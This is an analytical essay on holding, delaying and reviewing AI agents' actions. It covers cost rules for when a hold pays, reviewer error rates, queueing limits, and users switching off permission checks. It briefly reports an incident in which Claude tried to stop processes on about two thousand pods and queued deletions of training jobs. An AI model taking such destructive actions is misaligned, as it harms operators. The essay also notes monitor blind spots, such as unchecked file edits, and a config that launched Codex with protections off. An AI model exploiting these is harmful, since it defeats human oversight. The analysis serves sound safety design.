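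When a reviewer approved every request, staging with Cordon increased the average time for the dangerous tasks from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. When the reviewer refused the risky actions, the tasks took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

### When silence means consent

With a delayed commit, the system announces an action, waits for a set time and then carries it out unless someone objects. For example, an email service can give the sender 30 seconds to cancel a message. Similarly, a server can hide old branches for a week before deleting them, which gives the people who created them time to object.

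The advantage is that nobody has to answer when the action is fine, which is most of the time. But silence can mean that people agree, didn't see the notice, or saw it and didn't understand it. Suppose 90% of the authors who still need a branch read the notice within the week, and half of those recognise that they need it. Then 45% of the mistaken deletions are stopped and 55% go ahead. If the system had required a yes from each author, it would have kept the branches whose notices went unread.

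Treating silence as consent is reasonable when the people who would object are sure to hear about the action, can tell what it will do and can stop it easily. Being able to repair a mistake also helps. The approach is unsafe for a large payment at the start of a holiday, or for the customer deletion, where the people who would object are the customers and nobody has told them. It also works badly for an agent that sends dozens of notices a day, since people will stop reading them.

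The waiting period can end with a reversible step. For example, the server could move the branches to an archive after a week and delete them after six months, so that someone who missed the first notice would discover the loss while it was still easy to fix. Cordon is more cautious and discards staged changes when time runs out.

When a timer runs out, the system needs to make the same final check before acting as it does for an approved action. If a colleague adds work to a hidden branch on the sixth day, the system should not delete the branch on the seventh just because nobody objected to the original notice. The system also has to hold requests to outside services until the cancellation period ends, because the user can't rely on recalling them once they are sent.

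### A legal limit on delayed payments

Since 30 October 2024, British law has let a bank or other payment firm delay a payment by up to four business days if it suspects that a fraudster tricked the account holder into sending it. Such a payment looks genuine because it comes from the real account holder. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, describes the rule in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

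To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must form that suspicion by the end of the first business day after the order. According to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), the bank then has up to three more days to decide. For a payment ordered on a Monday, the bank would have to become suspicious by the end of Tuesday and decide by the end of Friday.

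The FCA says that a bank's suspicion needs a factual basis before the bank can delay a payment. An unusual payment may justify a first enquiry, but is not enough by itself to justify a delay. The bank may use the delay only to find out whether to make the payment, for example by contacting the customer or the police, and the delay must last no longer than this takes. The bank must also tell the customer about the delay, unless it comes to suspect the customer too.

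Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had found no further evidence. The FCA answered that delaying a payment does not change the grounds on which a bank can refuse it, so the bank has to make the payment unless it could have refused it without the delay. When a hold on an AI agent's action expires, refusing the action is safe more often, because the agent can usually ask again, whereas a customer whose bank refuses a payment may lose a house purchase.

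The bank must also cover interest and charges that the delay causes directly, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment. Even this partial liability gives the bank a reason not to delay payments carelessly.

Firms that responded to the FCA's consultation raised two problems that also affect agents. A customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank, so firms wanted to use the delay to talk the customer out of paying. The FCA confirmed that the rules do not prevent this. Firms also warned that a shop might mistake a delayed payment for a cancelled one and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. An agent can make the same mistake if the system doesn't clearly mark an action as pending rather than refused.

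### What the agent does during the wait

An agent with an action on hold can wait, work on something unrelated, or continue as if the action had succeeded. For example, while the customer deletion is on hold, the agent could wait, update the company's help pages, or start on a report about the remaining customers.

Waiting is the safest choice but wastes the most time. Claude Code waits by default when it defers an action, because the turn ends. The host program can resume the session with a new message, but Claude then answers without the result of the held action. Anthropic recommends resuming without a message until someone has decided on the action.

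Continuing unrelated work while an action is on hold avoids most of the waste caused by waiting. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, a transfer waited for approval while 16 transfers from other budgets were ready to go. All 16 went through during the wait when the system held only the budget concerned, but none did when it held everything. However, it is hard to tell which actions are unrelated. For example, two transfers from different accounts conflict if the accounts share a budget.

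The agent can also continue on the assumption that the action will succeed. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) recommends letting agents work from a snapshot of the data, as long as the system checks their work against the current data before it takes effect. If the data has changed, the system rejects the affected work and the agent does it again. Cordon also supports this approach, since the agent can read and build on its own staged files.

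Whether an agent saves time by continuing to work during a hold depends on how often reviewers approve. Suppose a hold lasts an hour and reviewers approve 90% of actions. An agent that waits loses an hour every time, while one that continues loses an hour's work only when the action is refused, an average of six minutes per hold, plus cleanup time. The risk grows if the agent builds one held action on another. With five in a row, the chance that reviewers approve all of them is 59% (0.9⁵), if the decisions are independent. The reviewer's job also becomes harder, as it does on Wikipedia when later edits pile up on an unreviewed one.

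The agent should also keep this provisional work inside the sandbox. It can draft the report on the remaining customers before the manager approves the deletion, and discard the draft if the manager says no. If it emails the report to the board first and the manager then refuses, the board will have the wrong number of customers.

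## When a hold is worth its cost

Every hold takes time, and most also take someone's attention. A hold is worthwhile only if it leads to a better decision than immediately approving or refusing the action. The table compares six holds on the points that affect this.

| Hold | Trigger | What the wait reveals | Who decides | When time runs out | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greylisting | Unknown mail server | Whether the sender retries | Nobody; a timely retry is enough | Message stays undelivered | Retry like an ordinary server |
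| Email quarantine | Spam, phishing or malware verdict | Nothing, unless someone looks | Recipient or administrator | Defender deletes the message | Replace the From address, as mailing lists do |
| Limit state in one stock | Best price reaches the edge of the band | Whether traders take or withdraw the orders | Other traders | Five-minute pause, then an auction | Trade a related security |
| Wikipedia review | New or unregistered editor | Almost nothing | Volunteer reviewer | No time limit | Become a trusted user first |
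| Second model checks a coding agent | Flagged command, or action outside the sandbox | What the model works out | The second model | Action does not run | Another command, a broad allow rule or full access |
| Person approves an agent's action | Rule, hook or monitor | What the reviewer finds out | User or manager | Varies; in Claude Code a deferred action never runs | Turn the prompts off |

### What the wait itself reveals

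In greylisting and limit states, the wait itself is a test, so nobody has to inspect the message or the trade. The test is whether the sender retries in greylisting, and whether traders respond to the price in a limit state. Only about 11% of limit states in 2025 became pauses.

A Wikipedia edit or an agent's action that is held for a person waits in a queue until a reviewer looks at it. New information arrives only during that review, which may take half a minute.

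A greylisting server needs a wait long enough for legitimate senders and spammers to behave differently. A hold that depends on a reviewer should usually be as short as possible, unless the reviewer needs time to ask a colleague. A server can greylist a thousand senders at once without making any of them wait longer, but one reviewer would need all day to get through a thousand commands.

For agents, a trial run is the closest thing to a wait that produces information by itself. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs a coding agent's command first, then gives a second model the user's task, the command and a report of its effects. If the second model approves, the system keeps the result. If not, the system tells the agent why and instructs it to choose a safer alternative. Because the information comes from running the command, it is available as soon as the command finishes, no matter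 how many other commands are waiting.

The approving model still has to interpret the results of a trial run. Its instructions are to look for anything the command has set up to run later, such as at the next installation or startup, and not to treat a lack of network traffic during the run as proof that the command is safe.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a monitor puts the chance that an action is harmful at p. Let H be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, B the loss if a harmless one is refused, and c the cost of review and delay. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the expected costs are:

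- approve at once: pH
- refuse at once: (1 − p)B
- hold: c

Holding is the cheapest choice when its cost, c, is below both the expected cost of approving, pH, and the expected cost of refusing, (1 − p)B. With hypothetical values of H = $10,000, B = $50 and c = $5, the expected cost of approving exceeds $5 when p is above 0.0005, and the expected cost of refusing exceeds $5 when p is below 0.90. The system should therefore approve actions with less than a 0.05% chance of harm, refuse those with more than a 90% chance, and hold everything in between.

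That range includes nearly every action a monitor could have any doubt about, such as deleting the old branches, because paying $5 for a perfect answer is worthwhile when a mistake costs $10,000.

The rule comes from work on automatic pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline to label a case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates it: the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess is higher than the loss from abstaining. If the loss is 1 for every wrong label and 0.1 for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The rule for agents differs only in assigning different losses to the two kinds of mistake.

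Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention, whoever handles the case afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the losses of the person who decides next, and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is uncertain about one unpigmented form of it. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They show that Chow's approach is the special case in which the next decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every example.

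In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag show that when all mistakes are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best system defers only if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They add that the same analysis can easily include a penalty for consulting the expert. A monitor's uncertainty therefore justifies a hold only if the reviewer is better at judging that particular action.

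### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose that the reviewer catches a share s of harmful actions and refuses a share f of harmless ones. The expected cost of holding becomes:

c + p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fB

The second term is the harm the reviewer lets through, and the third is the harmless work the reviewer refuses. A perfect reviewer has s = 1 and f = 0, which leaves only c.

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so s = 0.136. The study did not report how many harmless prompts they refused, so this calculation uses f = 0, the most favourable assumption. With the same dollar figures, a hold is cheapest only when p is between about 0.0037 and 0.0052. The volunteers who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger did better, with s = 0.758 and f = 0.142, which widens the range to between 0.0016 and 0.0154.

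The table gives the expected cost per action, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Chance of harm | Approve | Refuse | Hold, perfect reviewer | Hold, reviewer like the testers | Hold, reviewer like the ledger volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $2 | $50 | $5 | $7 | $13 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $50 | $5 | $14 | $15 |
| 0.45% | $45 | $50 | $5 | $44 | $23 |
| 1% | $100 | $50 | $5 | $91 | $36 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $45 | $5 | $869 | $253 |
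| 95% | $9,500 | $3 | $5 | $8,213 | $2,304 |

A careless reviewer narrows the range of harm probabilities in which a hold is worth its cost, mostly by lowering the top of the range from 90% to about 0.5%. When an action has a 10% chance of harm, refusing it loses $45 on average. Holding it for a perfect reviewer would save $40 of that, but a reviewer like the testers would approve most of the harmful actions and raise the average loss to $869. If a reviewer approves nearly everything, the system should refuse the most worrying actions itself instead of holding them for review.

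The ledger column is probably too favourable, because Hossain and colleagues measured those rates when half of all requests were harmful, and people miss more when harm is rare. The tester column may understate how well users judge when asked about permission instead of danger, since users know what they meant. The logic of learning to defer implies that a system should ask people what they wanted and leave the monitor to recognise dangerous commands.

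A hold helps most where approving and refusing cost the same, which here is at p = B/(H + B), or about 0.5%. If it isn't worthwhile there, it isn't worthwhile anywhere. Setting p to that value in the formula gives a quick test, which any hold has to pass:

c < (s − f) × HB/(H + B)

With H = $10,000 and B = $50, the last factor is $49.75. A hold is worth at most that much with a perfect reviewer, about $31 with the ledger volunteers, and $6.77 with the testers. After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught only about 5%. A hold is then worth at most $2.49, so no action would be worth holding if each hold cost $5.

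The last factor is always smaller than B, so a hold can never be worth more than the loss from a wrong refusal. This supports the choice that Anthropic and OpenAI made for their coding agents. According to Anthropic, an agent usually has to retry only once after an action is wrongly blocked. If that retry costs $1, a $5 review isn't worthwhile even if the reviewer is always right. But a bank can justify spending a lot of staff time reviewing a payment if refusing it could make the customer lose a house.

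A second model can be a much cheaper reviewer. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. About 1.1% of the actions that auto mode's fast check flags would then be harmful. Approving every flagged action would cost an average of $109 per action, and refusing every one would cost $49. Sending them to the slower check would cost about $14 per action, plus a small amount for running the model, because that check catches about 89% of the harmful actions and refuses about 5% of the harmless ones.

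*SARC* (2026), which proposes a framework for enforcing rules on agents, argues against having another language model check whether an action is acceptable, because this slows every step and is as unpredictable as the agent. It would use fixed tests on amounts, identities and types of action instead. The objection has merit for rules that such tests can express, but they can't determine whether the user meant the server. The measured error rates also suggest that the slower check is worth the delay, at least on the kind of work Anthropic tested.

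### When the estimate of harm is wrong

The rule requires p to be a real frequency, which means the monitor must be well calibrated. Among actions it rates at 0.4%, about four in every 1,000 should turn out to be harmful. Many monitors' scores only rank riskier actions above safer ones, so a score of 0.4 may correspond to almost any frequency.

Suppose a monitor estimates that 0.04% of a group of actions are harmful, when the true figure is 0.4%. With a perfect reviewer, the rule is to approve them, since 0.04% is below the lower threshold. Approving 10,000 such actions leads to an expected loss of $400,000, while holding them all would have cost $50,000. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* similarly argues that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of case and reports better results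 on satellite and aerial images. For agents, this might mean separate thresholds for deletions, payments and messages.

How much calibration matters depends on the reviewer. A rough estimate of p is enough with a perfect reviewer, because the top of the range is 1,800 times the bottom. With a reviewer like the testers, the top is only 1.4 times the bottom, so an estimate that is 50% too high can move an action from below the range to above it. To check p that precisely, an operator would need to label about 10,000 actions in the range to find about 40 harmful ones. Anthropic's set of real overreaching actions contained only 52.

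An estimate can also be right for one kind of work and wrong for another. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 17% of the actions auto mode blocks are harmful, but when only one in 10,000 is, that share falls to 2% at the same error rates. The error rates also change. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed a much larger share of harmful actions than the 17% Anthropic reported, particularly because some of the harm came through file edits that the monitor never checked. Changing the threshold would not catch those edits because they have no score.

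The rule is least reliable for very large losses. Anthropic reports an internal incident in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (units that run programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. If such an accident cost $10 million, a $5 review by a perfect reviewer would be worthwhile whenever the chance of harm was above one in two million. No monitor can estimate a probability that small. A fixed rule to hold all mass deletions avoids the problem because it requires no estimate.

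*SARC* gives a more general version of this argument. If a risky action brings a gain G and has a chance ε of a violation with penalty M, an agent that maximises its expected reward will take the risk whenever ε is below G/(G + M). Raising the penalty lowers this threshold but never to zero, so *SARC* keeps absolute prohibitions out of the calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. It weighs the benefit of an action against the downsides of interrupting the user, asking questions, undoing mistakes and intruding on privacy, but when the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it rules out any action with outside effects, though the agent can still ask.

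### How long the queue gets

The examples so far treat c as fixed at $5. In a queue, the cost of each hold depends on how many others are waiting.

Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there, or L = λW. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that the law holds because each item counted in the queue is also adding to its waiting time. The law doesn't depend on the order in which reviewers take requests, or on requests arriving steadily through the day. An operator who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third.

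Predicting the time in advance takes more assumptions. Suppose that one reviewer takes requests in order, that requests arrive at random, and that review times vary in a particular standard way (an exponential distribution). The average time from request to decision is then:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer who can handle 100 requests an hour spends an average of 36 seconds on each, close to the ledger volunteers' median of 33 seconds. The average time to a decision is 1.2 minutes if 50 requests arrive each hour, 6 minutes if 90 arrive, and 30 minutes if 98 arrive. By Little's law, an average of 9 requests are waiting or under review at 90 arrivals an hour, and 49 at 98. At 100 or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit.

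These figures are illustrative, and real review times probably vary more. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of people who check AI-generated work, breaks the average wait before a review starts into three factors: how busy the reviewer is, how much review times vary, and how long the average review takes. At 90 requests an hour, the assumptions above give a wait of 5.4 minutes. If every review took exactly 36 seconds, the wait would be half that. If 95% took 10 seconds and the rest took nearly nine minutes, the average review would still take 36 seconds, but the wait would rise to about 29 minutes.

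Agent approvals probably look more like the last case. Most requests need only a glance, but for a few the reviewer has to open files or ask a colleague. Separate queues can keep the quick requests from getting stuck behind the slow ones.

The size of the queue depends even more on what enters it. OpenAI's snapshot had 720 reviewed actions and 7 denials per 10,000. If agents took 100,000 actions a day in those proportions, people would have 7,200 requests to review. At 33 seconds each, that is 66 hours of work a day, which is more than eight people could do in eight-hour shifts. The company would need ten or eleven, because queues keep growing when reviewers have no spare time. If an automated reviewer made the first decision and a person saw only its 70 denials, the work would take about 39 minutes. But the person would never see a harmful action that the automated reviewer had approved.

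This is also only an illustration, because OpenAI's proportions depend on its sandbox settings and the 33-second figure comes from volunteers who judged other kinds of requests.

### When review comes too late

*SARC* requires every hold to have a deadline, based on how long the action can wait or still be undone. In its example, an agent may not place a purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves it, and the system refuses the order after 600 seconds without an answer. Under the same queueing assumptions, about 19% of requests would take longer than 600 seconds at 90 arrivals an hour, and about 72% at 98. The real shares would be somewhat lower because expired requests leave the queue, but the system would refuse every expired request without a manager's decision.

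The expiry default determines what those requests cost. Suppose that a fifth of holds expire, the chance of harm is 1% and the reviewer is otherwise perfect. Refusing the expired actions adds $9.90 to the average cost of a hold, and approving them adds $20. Approval is the cheaper default when the chance of harm is below 0.5%. But if expired actions are approved, anyone who can fill the queue can get a harmful action through by waiting, which is a good reason to refuse them anyway. *SARC* requires refusal, and argues that approval by default would make the hold meaningless whenever reviewers were busy.

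*SARC* also treats the trigger and the number of reviewers as one decision, because a stricter trigger sends more requests to the same people, and waits grow faster than the number of requests. It suggests telling agents the rules in advance so that they propose fewer actions that need a hold.

A few extra requests an hour can make a hold much more expensive. Suppose that each review uses 50 cents of the reviewer's time and that each hour a task waits costs $45. At 90 requests an hour, a hold costs $5, as in the earlier examples, but at 98 it costs $23. A hold was barely worth $5 with a reviewer like the testers, so it isn't worth $23.

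The extra eight requests each cost more than $23, because they also delay the other 90. They raise the total cost from $450 to $2,254 an hour, or about $225 for each extra request. A perfect reviewer can save at most $49.75 on any one action, so the operator would do better to approve or refuse those eight actions immediately, whichever is cheaper, even though each might look worth holding by itself.

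*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends preventing this with a limit on each reviewer's load. When requests exceed the limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also recommends inserting known bad actions into the approval stream to measure how many of them reviewers catch under their normal workload. That would give an operator a value of s from its own reviewers, which is more useful for the cost rule than a figure from someone else's study.

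### How delay drives people around the check

Users who face a long queue can loosen the checks, switch them off or stop using the agent. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' early interviews said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. Loosening the checks or switching them off is usually less safe than that. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections off.

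A stricter trigger can therefore let more harm through. The share of harm that a check stops is:

share of risky work still checked × share of harm caught there

Suppose that a check catches 80% of harmful actions and everyone leaves it on. The operator makes the trigger stricter, which raises the catch rate to 90% but lengthens the queue. If the longer queue leads users to move 20% of the work to sessions without the check, it catches only 72% of all harmful actions (0.8 × 0.9). Once more than about 11% of the work has moved, the stricter trigger catches fewer harmful actions than the original did.

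The threshold could be lower. People who run agents all day see the most requests and have the most reason to turn the requests off, so the users who do so may be a small share of all users but account for a large share of the actions. A longer queue also makes reviewers less effective if they hurry.

When frustrated users switch off the checks, fewer requests arrive and the remaining ones get faster answers, so an operator who looks only at waiting times would conclude that review was working better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests measures including the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. An operator should also count the actions that run without a check.

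Each part of this feedback has some evidence behind it. Anthropic measured how many sessions skip the checks and how the testers' catch rate fell as they answered more prompts. It also reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks, though this is a customer's story in a product announcement. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that frustration with approvals leads people to switch to full access. But none of them varied the delay and counted how many people stopped using the checks, so the claim that longer waits cause more bypassing is an inference, and nobody knows how large the effect is. Frequent interruptions may matter more than long ones.

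Anthropic could use its own records to help test whether people return to a checked mode when it interrupts them less. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team plans, but at first left it optional for enterprise customers. It could compare how the share of sessions without checks changed in the two groups. A trial that randomly assigned users to different settings would give a clearer result, because enterprise customers differ from the others in many ways and administrators make some choices for them.
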